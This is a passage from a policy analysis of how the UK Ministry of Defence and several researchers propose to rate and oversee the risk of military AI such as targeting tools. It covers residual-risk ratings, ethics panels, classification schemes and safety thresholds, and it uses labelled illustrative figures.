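| Severe or critical | The Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |

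A project can therefore go to a minister even if it is too cheap to be referred on cost alone. This is a strength, because cheap software can contribute to a great many deaths.

The directive doesn't explain what separates a major impact from a severe one. The Ministry of Defence left the framework for assessing risk to a second volume of guidance and gave staff a preliminary internal version in the meantime. An outsider with only the directive can see what follows from each rating but can't work out which rating a given tool should get.

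The British rules use "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice. The risk rating is required, but an independent check of the ethics work on large or significantly risky projects is only recommended, as is an expert check of the AI's output when it supports a risky decision. A team in a hurry will probably drop the independent check first, so requiring it would make more sense. Teams may also adapt requirements they cannot meet if they assess and manage the extra risk. Unlike the American waivers of 2024, these adaptations have no expiry date.

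The rule for special-attention uses has another gap. Teams must refer these uses to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which sets the ministry's AI policy, "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership". If that condition applies to weapons, as the grammar suggests, teams would not have to refer a lethal tool with a moderate rating. The ministry could fix this by requiring teams to refer every lethal use.

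The strongest rule requires the ministry's staff to safely stop developing or using a system if significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening or the risks are catastrophic. They cannot resume until they can manage the risks. They must also withdraw a system that behaves outside its acceptable bounds until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

However, the rule does not specify who must give the order, and in a war this could matter more than the wording of the threshold. A junior analyst may be the first to notice that a targeting tool keeps proposing clinics, while the commander who could switch it off is waiting for the next list of targets. The duty also depends on somebody noticing the harm, which can take weeks after an air strike.

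### A document summariser and a targeting tool

Suppose clerks at an army headquarters use a language model to summarise the minutes of meetings about canteen contracts. Used this way, the model is an ordinary office tool with low-risk output, and the directive doesn't apply. The clerks are still responsible for checking what it writes.

Intelligence officers then start using the same model to summarise reports about sites in enemy territory. Its output is no longer low-risk, so the officers need an assessment. One obvious risk is that the model leaves out a qualification. For example, a 12-page report might mention on page nine that a barracks closed in 2016, while the summary just calls it a barracks. The omission wastes a few minutes if officers always open the original before they act, but it could contribute to deaths if they paste the summary into a target file.

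The team might rate this use as moderate because officers are supposed to open the originals, and the Army could then approve it without asking anyone else. The team would have to label the summaries as AI-generated, test the model across its intended conditions and monitor its performance. It would be sensible for the test reports to include qualifications in places that are easy to miss. The team could also log how often officers open the originals, which would take little effort and show whether the moderate rating was justified.

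A tool that nominates buildings for attack is a much harder case. A single wrong nomination could kill dozens of people, so the potential impact is extremely severe. The British rating has to take account of the deaths that bad advice could cause. The developers might still argue that the tool needs no special attention because it only gives advice and has no kinetic effect, but this would matter less than it would under the American directive on autonomous weapons.

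The team would have to define the tool's operational design domain, test the tool across that domain and at its edges, and show that the tool behaves safely outside the domain. The team would also have to look for ways an enemy could mislead the tool. If the tool came from another country, the responsible senior officer would have to be satisfied, through delegates, that it met British policy.

The directive also requires teams to keep version control over all data that influences the AI's output, including metadata. For a targeting tool, this would presumably cover a building's label and the date of that label. Such a record would have helped investigators after the Minab strike but would not have prevented it, because tracking a label does not verify that it is correct.

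The Ministry of Defence allows that when AI replaces people, a team may be able to argue that the AI poses no more risk than the people did. This seems fair for route planning, the ministry's example, but it is dangerous for a tool that nominates targets. Suppose analysts nominate 20 buildings a day and get 1% of them wrong, which is one mistake every five days. Software with the same error rate that nominates 400 buildings a day makes four mistakes a day, 20 times as many as the analysts. The comparison should therefore be of total expected harm rather than harm per decision.

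Without safeguards, the targeting tool would surely be rated critical. But the team would add an automatic check against public maps and reviews by an analyst and a commander, and could then argue for a lower rating.

### Safeguards that nobody has tested

The directive bases the level of approval on residual risk, which it defines as how severe a risk is with safeguards in place and "working as intended". A team therefore assumes its safeguards work when it calculates the rating that determines who will examine them. The directive requires senior leaders to keep proportionate evidence for their decisions about risk, but the definition of the rating doesn't depend on that evidence.

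Small doubts about several safeguards can add up to a very large error. Suppose the tool nominates 200 buildings a week and 2% of them are civilian, which makes four wrong nominations a week. The invented figures below compare what the team assumes about its safeguards with what a test might find:

| Safeguard | Errors caught, as the team assumes | Errors caught in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check against public maps | 80% | 50% |
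| Analyst looks at a recent image | 90% | 30% |
| Commander approves or rejects | 50% | 10% |
| Wrongful strikes per year | 2 | 66 |

The share of errors that get past all the safeguards is the product of the shares that each one misses. This is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1%, under the team's assumptions, and 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 32%, using the test results. No single assumption was wildly unreasonable, but together they made the tool look more than 30 times safer than it was. The calculation also treats the safeguards as independent, but a commander who knows that an analyst has checked the image will probably look less carefully.

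The optimistic team also gets an easier reviewer, so the teams that most need an outside challenge are the least likely to get one, even if everyone is honest. If the optimistic team persuades itself that the residual risk is moderate, its own service can approve the tool, and nobody at the top of the ministry has to ask how it arrived at 90%. A team that admitted it didn't know would have to go to the Second Permanent Secretary.

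The ministry still has decent reasons to use residual risk. Nearly every weapon is extremely dangerous without its safeguards, so if the ministry ignored them, most lethal systems would be rated critical. The Second Permanent Secretary would then have to approve a long queue of systems, with little time for each. Teams would also have less reason to add safeguards, since a tool with good ones would get the same rating as one without them. And if the team estimates it properly, residual risk is the danger that civilians and soldiers will actually face.

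These are good reasons to consider residual risk when deciding whether to approve a tool, but less convincing reasons for using it to choose the approver. The ministry could instead choose the approver by how much harm the tool could do if its safeguards failed, and then let that person judge how good the safeguards are.

If that would create too long a queue, the ministry could let a safeguard lower the risk rating only after someone has tested it. For example, the team could not claim its analysts as a safeguard until testers had planted civilian buildings in practice lists and counted how many the analysts caught. New targeting tools would start near the top of the scale and move down once the team had tested the people as well as the software.

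### The responsible AI senior officers

The ministry expects each defence organisation to run this system for itself. By October 2025, 17 organisations had nominated a responsible AI senior officer. The 17 include the Army, the Ministry of Defence Police, the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters and AWE, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads. The officer must make sure the organisation has suitable procedures and training, and a way to pass serious problems upwards. Each organisation also sends the ministry an annual statement of ethical assurance, with evidence that auditors can check.

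The officers' job is narrower than the title suggests. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which summarises these statements, the officers do not develop, test or certify AI, and are not responsible for assuring individual systems. The ministry learns from the statement that an organisation has a way of checking its AI. This is useful because some American offices in the GAO's survey could not say they had one. But a minister who sees the words "ethical assurance" could easily think that somebody has vouched for a particular tool.

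The ministry admitted that its work on responsible AI was at a "formative stage", with gaps in skills, data management and the integration of AI into existing governance. More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. A minority said they weren't yet using AI. Some officers relied on technical experts who gave advice alongside their own main jobs. The statements stressed the value of dedicated teams, particularly for larger organisations with many AI projects.

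The ministry also concluded that the amount of governance matched the amount of AI activity. This is weak evidence, because the organisations were reporting on themselves. An organisation that had overlooked half its AI projects would also have thought its governance matched its activity.

The most promising idea in the document is to place responsible AI officers inside units, where they would pass on guidance, report incidents and have direct access to the senior officer. The Ministry of Defence compares this to how armed forces handle accidents, and reports that early examples have worked well. A senior officer at headquarters is unlikely to hear that a recognition system fails at dusk unless someone in the unit has the job of reporting it. Such reports would also help the ministry correct ratings that turned out to be wrong.

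### Rating a web of systems

Rating each use case separately works best when a system has one job and clear boundaries. The ministry's largest AI targeting project, the Digital Targeting Web, has neither. The government announced it in 2025, and it is supposed to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the armed services. General Sir Richard Barrons, a retired officer who helped write the government's 2025 defence review, told a parliamentary committee in July 2026 that it would support decisions "including ranking targets and allocating them to weapons systems", according to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026). The government's latest investment plan gives the project £1.8 billion, as the same campaign group reported in *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026).

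The Digital Targeting Web will be a series of connected systems, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. In *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a study for the London defence think tank RUSI, Noah Sylvia calls it an "initiative" because it was never meant to deliver a single product. The government promised a minimum version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027.

Suppose one program in the web finds vehicles in an image, another matches them to a database, a third ranks them and a fourth proposes a weapon. Each is right 98% of the time, and each team rates its own program as moderate risk. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole chain is right only 92% of the time (0.98^4), so about one proposal in 13 contains an error. All four teams could follow the procedure without anyone rating the whole chain, which is what a commander uses.

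The Ministry of Defence anticipated part of this problem. Teams must consider failures that spread from one system to another, and the senior officers must make sure that their organisations capture risks arising from other AI projects. But teams can consider these failures without rating the whole chain of systems. The ministry could treat each route from sensor to weapon as a separate use case and test it with planted errors. Because two parts of the ministry jointly lead the web, it would also need to decide which is responsible for the rating.

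RUSI recommends exercises that test the connections at realistic scale, and these exercises would be a good opportunity to plant such errors. It also wants the ministry to deal with shortages of digital skills in the organisations that design, assure and operate the web, and to balance assurance against operational pace.

The ministry wants to develop AI quickly. In January 2026 it named 26 companies that would develop decision-support software under Asgard, an Army targeting programme, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026). Drone Wars UK reported that the ministry has also given £100 million to a taskforce for rapid AI development, with exemptions from "standard financial and procedural controls". It is unclear whether those controls include the ethical risk assessment, but if they do, some of the fastest projects will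 have the least evidence to support them.

Ministers may also change the standard officials use to judge every case. The 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate" human involvement in selecting and attacking targets. In 2026 some officials were pushing to make that involvement optional, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop, but that the armed forces must also be able to remove the human from the loop when required.

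The case for this is serious, because a ship under attack by dozens of drones may not have time for a person to approve each shot. But the ministry's whole argument against a list depends on teams being able to make almost any system acceptable by building in human control. If human control becomes optional for some weapons, the ministry will need either another reason to believe those weapons are safe or a list of the circumstances in which it will allow them.

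### The ethics panel

The ministry set up its AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021 to bring in outside experts. Members at its eleventh meeting, in December 2025, included an engineer from the arms maker BAE Systems, academics from Oxford and Portsmouth, the head of an analytics company and Richard Moyes, a co-founder of Article 36, which campaigns against harmful weapons. A specialist working at the Pentagon's AI office attended in a personal capacity. The panel had a better mix than most defence panels. Moyes had no obvious reason to please the ministry, and the BAE engineer could explain what a supplier would find practical, though BAE has an interest in how strict the rules are.

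The panel advised on principles, policies and frameworks. The Ministry of Defence says the panel was instrumental in developing the five ethical principles, and it later reviewed draft policies and real case studies. Its influence on the rating procedure itself is difficult to trace. According to the ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023), the panel advised in September 2023 that teams might need help balancing the principles against military necessity. The directive issued 14 months later made the senior officers responsible for ensuring that teams identify and manage such trade-offs. The panel may well have prompted this requirement, but the ministry's own staff could also have thought of it.

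According to Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023), documents that the ministry released under freedom of information law showed that independent members of the panel had repeatedly asked for openness, but the ministry refused to publish the panel's minutes and reports. The ministry has since published minutes, though parts of those from April 2023 are redacted.

The Ministry of Defence describes the panel as an advisory body with no power to make decisions and no formal place in the ministry's governance. The panel is not in the table of approvers, and the directive doesn't require any project to go before it, even a critical one. A team could therefore take a targeting tool from first assessment to final approval without any of the panel's outside members hearing of it.

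The panel also had little time. Its December meeting lasted 90 minutes and covered a reorganisation of the ministry, a new AI policy and a talk on targeting software. If all eleven meetings were that long, the members spent about 16 hours together in nearly five years. The previous meeting had been in February 2025, more than nine months earlier. Members asked to meet more often, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), and officials promised to draw up a schedule. The officials had not yet confirmed who would chair the panel.

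The advice itself was good. Members wanted the new policy to cover AI agents and the ethical risks of *not* using AI. They also wanted people to have definite ways to disagree with a machine. They suggested keeping track of the many smaller decisions that different AI systems had informed. Tracking these decisions would help with a chain like the Digital Targeting Web, where an error may enter several steps before anyone chooses a target.

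Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, a guest speaker, argued that a targeting tool's false output causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. He concluded that safeguards should focus on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore the tool. That is right when the tool wrongly nominates a building as a target, but less helpful when a summary leaves out a warning, because the officer reading it has nothing to challenge.

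The December meeting may have been the panel's last. Drone Wars UK reported in autumn 2026 that the ministry had replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group, and remarked that the ministry apparently preferred experts to ethics. The new name is weak evidence that oversight will suffer, since engineers who could see test results might do more to keep a bad targeting tool out of service than ethicists who saw only draft policies.

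However expert the group is, its members would need to see actual ratings. They could not review every project, but each year they could review ten assessments picked at random, plus those of every targeting tool, and ask each team what evidence it had that its safeguards worked. If the ministry also had to publish its replies, with secret details removed, teams would have a good reason to test those safeguards before the group asked.

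## Classification schemes proposed by researchers

The British ministry leaves each team to rate its own project, so two teams with similar tools can arrive at different ratings. Some researchers have tried to write rules that leave less to judgement, but they disagree about what an official should look at. Some look at how much a weapon does by itself, or whether it relies on machine learning, while others care more about how thoroughly it has been tested and how often it fails.

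### Sorting by what the system does

The most detailed scheme is by Panwar (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, a book that the Dutch defence ministry funded. It describes every weapon by five properties:

- autonomy: semi-autonomous, fully autonomous, or still learning after it enters service
- structure: a single platform such as a tank, a network of separate sensors, decision-makers and launchers, or a swarm
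- target: equipment only, targets whose destruction may kill people, or people whom the weapon seeks out
- role: purely defensive, or anything else
- destructive power: nuclear or not

A weapon counts as fully autonomous if it identifies and engages targets without a person's approval, even if a supervisor could step in. Panwar doubts that a supervisor could do much in a fast battle, and the Patriot crews' experience supports this doubt.

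The properties allow 108 combinations (3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2), which Panwar reduced to ten classes of weapon. Those ten fill the top three levels of risk, and software that doesn't release weapons fills the bottom two:

| Level | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| 1. Unacceptable | Fully autonomous nuclear weapons; weapons that go on learning in service; fully autonomous weapons that seek out people |
| 2. High | Semi-autonomous nuclear weapons; swarms; fully autonomous weapons on a single platform; the decision-making part of a fully autonomous network |
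| 3. Medium | Sensors and launchers in a fully autonomous network; fully autonomous weapons that can only defend; all other semi-autonomous weapons |
| 4. Trust requirements | Critical decision support, such as software that suggests attack options |
| 5. Negligible | Everything else, such as maintenance software |

Under Panwar's scheme, nobody should develop anything at level 1. The other levels call for safeguards that get stricter as the risk rises, but Panwar left most of the details for later. Unlike the British ratings, the levels don't reflect how likely a particular system is to fail.

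The scheme's main problem is that it treats every weapon as riskier than any software that only advises. It ranks a drone whose pilot approves each shot (level 3) as riskier than software that recommends a thousand targets in a day (level 4), which is hard to defend after Minab.

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, ignore the line between weapons and advice. They would give a system extra oversight if it meets both of these conditions:

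- It needs machine learning or similar methods to function, and those methods bring risks such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably, drifting after deployment or getting worse in unfamiliar surroundings.
- At least one capability that needs those methods contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a person oversees it.

The researchers call such systems "AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems", a confusing name for software that may only produce a list. But their definition covers the software that worries people most, and their 26 examples include Maven and Lavender as well as armed drones.

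The definition used by Simmons-Edler and colleagues also excludes some dangerous machines. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the 1980s that finds and destroys radars by itself, is excluded because its simple tracking is predictable, although Panwar's rules rate it High risk. Patriot would also be excluded, since programmers wrote its rules by hand. These exclusions fit the researchers' aim of singling out the new risks of machine learning, but an official who is trying to prevent deaths shouldn't care whether an error came from machine learning or from hand-written rules.

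The other limitation is that the answer is only yes or no. An official with 378 projects would learn which ones need attention, but not which to examine first. Simmons-Edler and colleagues do single out the worst uses. They would ban AI from nuclear launch decisions, even with a human overseeing it, and ban "AI generals" that give orders to soldiers. For the other uses that need attention, they want governments to agree on tests, including tests in conditions that differ from the training data, and to keep revising those tests through a voluntary international group.

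Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, think the word "AI" is itself part of the problem, because it lumps together systems that go wrong in different ways. They sort military systems into four loose families:

- decision support, which includes processing intelligence and nominating targets
- autonomous weapons, from missiles that steer themselves only for the last stretch to swarms
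- process optimisation, such as maintenance, aerial refuelling and war-gaming
- bureaucracy, such as searching regulations and answering email

Faults vary even within a family. Software that recognises faces may do worse on some ethnic groups. Software that monitors enemy radio traffic may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. Maintenance software is trained mostly on data from machines that survived. When an aircraft crashes, its data may be lost, so the training data include too few of the failures that matter most. An official who had heard only that "AI is biased" would probably not think to look for this gap.

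Wood and colleagues admit that their list is incomplete. They deliberately leave out where and how an army uses each system, and they do not assign risk levels. An official can use the list to decide what to ask about a system, but not whether to approve it.

Some of the questions also need care. Wood and colleagues point out that the more than 800,000 frames used to train a South Korean anti-tank missile would make only 3.7 to 9.25 hours of film, depending on the frame rate, and they question whether that is enough. The number of frames alone does very little to settle this, because they might be plenty if they show 800,000 different scenes but would be inadequate if they all show one tank driving around a field.

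### Sorting by the evidence

Another approach classifies systems by readiness rather than by type. The Pentagon already does this for hardware with technology readiness levels, a scale that runs from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (system proven in operation). Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that the scale overstates the readiness of AI. A recognition system could reach level 7 by working as a prototype in the field, then fail when it encounters something unlike its training data.

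They would add five criteria:

- **Alignment:** the system's behaviour stays within its commanders' goals, the rules of engagement and ethical limits.
- **Justified confidence:** tests, including tests under stress, show that it works reliably and within acceptable risk.
- **Governance:** someone is accountable for it, tracks its versions, monitors it and can shut it off.
- **Data readiness:** the training and test data are good enough, and varied enough, for the mission.
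- **Human readiness:** the users have trained with it, know its limits and have procedures for using it.

A system must meet a minimum standard on each of the five criteria. This is much better than averaging the scores, because strong test results can't make up for operators who don't know when to distrust the system. The result can also change with the setting. If a drone's software was trained only on summer images, it scores badly on data for winter operations but may still be acceptable for summer ones.

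Browne and Bailey would let a system proceed with a criterion only partly met if the need is urgent and commanders know about the shortfall. In other cases, they say a low score on alignment or confidence should stop the project. They don't explain how to tell these cases apart, and they don't set passing scores. For example, they consider a model that makes things up 10% of the time not ready, but they don't say what rate would be acceptable.

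The researchers acknowledge that much still depends on judgement. Alignment is partly a matter of values, governance is hard to measure, and assessments of human readiness can be subjective. They propose using an independent team of assessors, since developers tend to be optimistic about their own work. This would help with the optimism, but two independent teams could still disagree about what "good enough" means.

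### How safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that engineers worked out how to set pass marks decades ago, and that the AI industry is ignoring them. One example is the safety integrity level, which states how often a safeguard may fail when something calls on it:

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure when needed |
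|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

A valve that must shut off a gas leak at level 3, for instance, may stick at most once in 1,000 emergencies.

Khlaaf and Myers West follow Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to tolerate. Engineers then turn that decision into a threshold, and developers have to show that their system meets it in its intended use. Starr developed these methods during a nuclear arms race, so a race with China is a poor reason to abandon them.

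General test scores don't count as evidence that an AI system is safe or reliable for a particular military use. Aviation authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements. Similarly, a language model's skill at puzzles is little evidence of whether it can choose targets.

If this is right, a lot of current AI is not reliable enough. Maven's reported accuracy of 60% means it got 40% of objects wrong, four times the highest rate allowed at level 1. The radar network that scored 96.8% on familiar ground would reach only level 1 there, and on unfamiliar ground it got 77% wrong. Even a much better model would be hard to certify at level 3 or 4, because confirming such low failure rates takes so many trials. Errors also accumulate when one program's output feeds into another. Khlaaf and Myers West cite an Israeli program that estimated the number of civilians in an area from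 mobile phone data, and so missed children without phones. If another program has already picked the wrong building, an undercount like that can make attacking it look acceptable.

The AI Now Institute concludes that the missing evidence strongly supports a moratorium on military AI until developers can provide it. The strongest version of this argument is that the burden of proof should fall on developers, because people shouldn't be put at risk to find out how often a system kills the wrong people.

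One objection is that war has no safe default. A power company can leave a reactor switched off if it can't show that the reactor is safe, but an army under attack that rejects a target-recognition system will keep firing, with tired soldiers choosing the targets. Panwar makes the related point that guided weapons spare civilians whom unguided ones would kill, and that more autonomy may save soldiers, whose lives also count.

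Suppose soldiers at dusk mistake 8% of civilian lorries for military ones, and a program mistakes 4%. If 500 civilian lorries pass, the soldiers will pick out 40 to attack and the program 20. A safety threshold of 1% error would rule out the program, so the army would rely on the soldiers and attack 20 more civilian lorries. On this view, the fair test is whether the software does better than the people it replaces.

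Khlaaf and Myers West reject that test. They argue that safety depends on the harm a system causes while attempting its job, so a system that performs as well as a person isn't necessarily safe. They add that AI failures differ unpredictably from human ones.

The second point is a strong one, but I think it shows something narrower than they want.

Average error rates are not enough to compare people with software. If 100 gun crews use their own eyes, a new kind of camouflage net will fool some of them. If they all use the same program, the net may fool every crew at once, and testers could not tell this from an average error rate of 4%. They can allow for this by comparing people and software in the worst conditions as well as typical ones.

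Comparison with humans is still a demanding test for suppliers. Maven was well behind human analysts in the published figures, so at that time it would have failed as a replacement for them, though it might still have helped them.

The claim that war has no safe baseline is only partly true, because doing nothing is sometimes a real option. An army planning the first day of a war can leave a doubtful building off the target list, and an agency can choose not to use a lie detector. An absolute threshold is fair in such cases. But a warship with missiles coming at it has to do something, so comparing AI with people makes more sense there.

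Two details weaken the case for excluding so many models. First, safety integrity levels apply to safeguards, and a recogniser doesn't have to be one. An army could safely use a mediocre recogniser if a separate device reliably kept the missile inside an empty stretch of desert. Second, American military safety rules let sufficiently senior officials accept serious risks, so the rules are less absolute than the comparison with reactors suggests. The thresholds are a good reason not to use a weak model as the final safeguard against a missile hitting a school, but they don't justify excluding it from every military use.

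Starr's point about who decides would still hold even if everyone accepted the comparison with humans, because someone would have to decide how much better than a person the software must be. A company that sells the software is a bad choice for that role.

### One drone, five schemes

Suppose an army flies an unarmed drone over a road. A neural network labels the vehicles in the video, and a language model ranks them by how urgently the army should attack them. An officer reads the list and tells the artillery what to hit. In tests over open desert, the network labelled 94% of vehicles correctly, and the language model ranked 94% of those sensibly. The officers have had no training with the system, and the army now wants to use it near a town.

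The table also covers two variations. In one, the same software ranks the army's own lorries for repair. In the other, the drone carries a missile and attacks the top vehicle on the list without human approval.

| Scheme | Ranks lorries for repair | Ranks targets for an officer | Attacks by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panwar | Negligible | Trust requirements, or perhaps Medium | High |
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | No extra oversight | Extra oversight | Extra oversight |
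| Browne and Bailey | Lighter check | Not ready | Not ready |
| Wood and colleagues | Maintenance software | Image recognition plus target nomination by a language model; no verdict | Autonomous weapon; no verdict |
| Khlaaf and Myers West | Depends on the harm a late repair could do | Misses level 1 unless the officer catches errors | Misses level 1 |

Researchers largely agree about the uses at either end of the scale. Nobody is very worried about the repair list, and everyone who offers an opinion on the armed drone wants it tightly controlled. The disagreement is mainly about the middle column, where Maven belongs.

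Panwar rates this case leniently because an officer, not the software, releases the weapon. Yet the scheme also counts sensors and decision-makers as parts of a networked weapon. A rater who treated the drone, the software and the guns as one system would call it a semi-autonomous weapon and raise its rating to Medium. The officer's role does not affect how Simmons-Edler and colleagues classify the case.

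The two programs do worse against the failure thresholds together than either would alone. Each is wrong 6% of the time, which is within level 1. If their errors are independent, together they get 88.4% right (0.94 × 0.94), so they fail 11.6% of the time and miss level 1. If tests showed that the officer caught half of the errors, the failure rate would fall to 5.8% and the whole system would narrowly meet level 1. That would still be a terrible rate for choosing what to shell near a town, and a society might reasonably demand level 3.

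The schemes depend on different facts. If the army trained its officers and added pictures of the town, Browne and Bailey might approve the system, but neither Panwar nor Simmons-Edler and colleagues would change their verdicts. If programmers replaced both models with handwritten rules that made the same mistakes, Simmons-Edler and colleagues would drop the system from their list, even though it would be just as dangerous to the people on the road.

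Naming a system's parts, as Wood and colleagues do, suggests a way to test it, though it doesn't help decide whether a use is unsafe or unreliable. For example, a language model's ranking of vehicles may depend on the order in which they appear in its prompt. Testers could shuffle the vehicles and check whether the same lorry still ranks first. They might not think of this test if the paperwork listed only an "AI targeting tool".

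An official could reasonably combine several of these ideas. To pick out projects for review quickly, the official could ask whether the software contributes to a decision about lethal force, and drop the requirement that it use machine learning. The five readiness criteria are decent questions for the review itself. Someone accountable still has to choose the final number for each use, because neither the initial question nor the criteria provide it.

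### Would two raters agree?

No defence body appears to have adopted any of the four schemes. Browne is an Air Force test pilot and Lushenko works at the US Army War College, but both papers give the writers' own views, and neither reports a trial. Engineers in other industries do use safety integrity levels, though.

Panwar came closest to a trial by rating more than 25 real weapons and seven generic systems, but worked alone. None of the papers reports asking two people to rate the same systems separately, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree.

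There are signs that two people using Panwar's scheme would often put the same system on different levels. Panwar gives the American XQ-58 Valkyrie drone and a drone swarm that Israel used against Hamas the same values on all five properties: both are fully autonomous, offensive, lethal, non-nuclear swarms. But the scheme places the Valkyrie at High and the Israeli swarm at Medium, apparently because the swarm counts as the sensors and launchers of a network. The five properties therefore don't determine the level, so two people could agree on all of them and still classify a system differently.

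Missing facts also cause disagreement. The Turkish Kargu-2 drone is High risk on Panwar's list, but would be Unacceptable if it could recognise faces and hunt particular people. Some reports said it could, and others denied it. Outsiders can't see how autonomous a weapon is, and its owner may be able to change that with a software setting. Simmons-Edler and colleagues have a similar problem with one of their examples, the Estonian ground robot THeMIS. They say its autonomy covers navigation and "potentially" targeting, but without targeting it wouldn't meet their second condition.

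A ministry could measure agreement cheaply. It would give two officials the same 100 project descriptions, keep them apart, and compare the results. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who call most projects low-risk will often agree by luck. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of projects on which the two officials agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each official calls 80 projects low-risk and 20 high-risk. By chance they would agree on 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The projects they disagreed on would show which rules need rewriting.

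### A record of errors

Two raters can also agree and both be wrong. To check their judgements, a ministry needs to know how its systems fail in practice, but there is little evidence on this. *Artificial Intelligence and War*, a report by Kuntz published by CSIS in June 2025, attributes AI errors to flaws in the training data, the workings of the algorithm, or the user's interpretation of the result. For a hypothetical drone that ranks vehicles, these might be a lack of pictures of towns, a ranking that changes with the order of the vehicles, and an officer who takes first place on the list to mean certainty. Kuntz found that researchers inside and outside the Pentagon had done only limited work to identify such errors systematically. Individual programmes sometimes had excellent measurements, but Kuntz found no sign of any that worked across the department.

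Kuntz is no opponent of military AI. The report favours a vast network that would find an invading force and fire on it, perhaps autonomously, and argues that commanders can't responsibly use one until they can predict its mistakes. It asks the defense secretary to:

- have selected combatant commands, including those for Europe, the Indo-Pacific and special operations, compete with a reorganised CDAO to build tools that measure and predict the accuracy of AI, then choose the best after a few years
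- give those commands money and purchasing powers for two to four years, so that they can work out how to fight with AI and test their ideas in closely measured war games
- add experts in warfare and analysis to the CDAO, or create a new office that has them
- make sure that JASON, the scientists who dismissed voice stress analysis, includes leading academic experts on AI

The competition is an attractive idea because a command that has to use the software in combat has good reason to want accurate numbers. It might be rather one-sided, given the vacant posts in the CDAO's Responsible AI Division. Several generations of models will come out in those few years, so the winning tools would need to rerun the same tests on each new generation.

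## Outside experts as standard-writers and testers

The researchers who proposed these classification schemes could not make a defence ministry use them. Other outside experts have written standards or tested software at a government's invitation. This ought to give them more influence, but that depends mostly on what the government lets them see and whether anyone has to act on their findings.

### The European Defence Agency's working group

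The European Defence Agency helps EU governments develop and buy military equipment together. In September 2023 it held a workshop on trusted AI for more than 200 people, then set up a working group to advise ministries and arms companies. The group's white paper, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), lists 42 members. About two-thirds worked for companies, including five at the French arms maker Thales. Only four came from defence ministries (two from Italy's and one each from Spain's and Romania's), two gave universities as their employers, and a few more came from research institutes and EU bodies.

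The members were volunteers, so their employers presumably bore the cost. This favours big companies, because Thales can spare five engineers more easily than a university department can spare one lecturer.

The EU's defence ministries approved the white paper in December 2024, but the group wrote that its recommendations create no commitment or obligation for any member state. The EU's AI Act, which does bind companies, excludes systems used only for military purposes.

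The group's most practical product is probably its list of risks. The European Defence Agency's *Risk Assessment Guideline for AI-Based Systems Annex* (2025) has 19 entries, each with the possible damage, the properties to measure and some remedies. Three of them, slightly simplified, are:

| Risk | Possible damage | What to measure | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data unlike the real world | Poor performance in the field, unpredictable behaviour in unusual cases | Bias, reliability, reproducibility | Collect more varied data, test with blurred or darkened pictures, retrain on the weak spots |
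| Unreliable confidence | High confidence in wrong answers | Reliability, reproducibility | Test on realistic data, make the software show more of its reasons |
| Unsuitable model design | Too weak or too slow for the job | Explainability, robustness | Compare hardware, check the quality of the design |

An official could check which entries on this list apply to each project. The entry on unreliable confidence describes the fault in the Air Force's 2021 experiment, where the software was far more confident than it was accurate. Other entries are less useful. Measuring a model's explainability, for example, won't reveal that it is too slow to track a missile.

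The list sorts most risks by the stage of a project at which they arise, so it doesn't show which military uses are dangerous. The working group recommended a European repository that would sort risks by use case and impact, and would be continuously updated with evidence from real projects. An official with several hundred projects needs something very close to this, but there is little public sign that anyone has built it.

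The white paper is strongest on retraining. The group imagines an enemy who covers anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation overnight, so that a fighter aircraft's recogniser no longer detects them. The air force wants to retrain the recogniser before the next mission but has no time to repeat all the original tests. The group wants the authorities that approve weapons to help develop a formal method for trading off safety against mission needs, with set stages of testing for each update. It admits that this method does not exist yet.

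Elsewhere in the paper, the group calls enemy deception, such as painting tanks pink, a "very remote concern" while AI still struggles to drive a vehicle cross-country without GPS. This contradicts the passage about vegetation, possibly because six sub-groups drafted the paper in parallel. The vegetation passage is more reliable, because camouflage already defeats much automatic targeting in Ukraine.

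Another annex, the European Defence Agency's *Reference Frameworks and Toolkits Examples Annex* (2025), sets out a ten-step process for developing military AI, with a review after every step. The head of the research team reviews the original idea, military reviewers join once there are experiments, and software engineers check the prototype. The last step is monitoring the system in service. Reviews therefore continue throughout the life of a project, whereas the British ethics panel saw mostly policies and case studies. The annex also describes tools for testing AI, including some commercial products.

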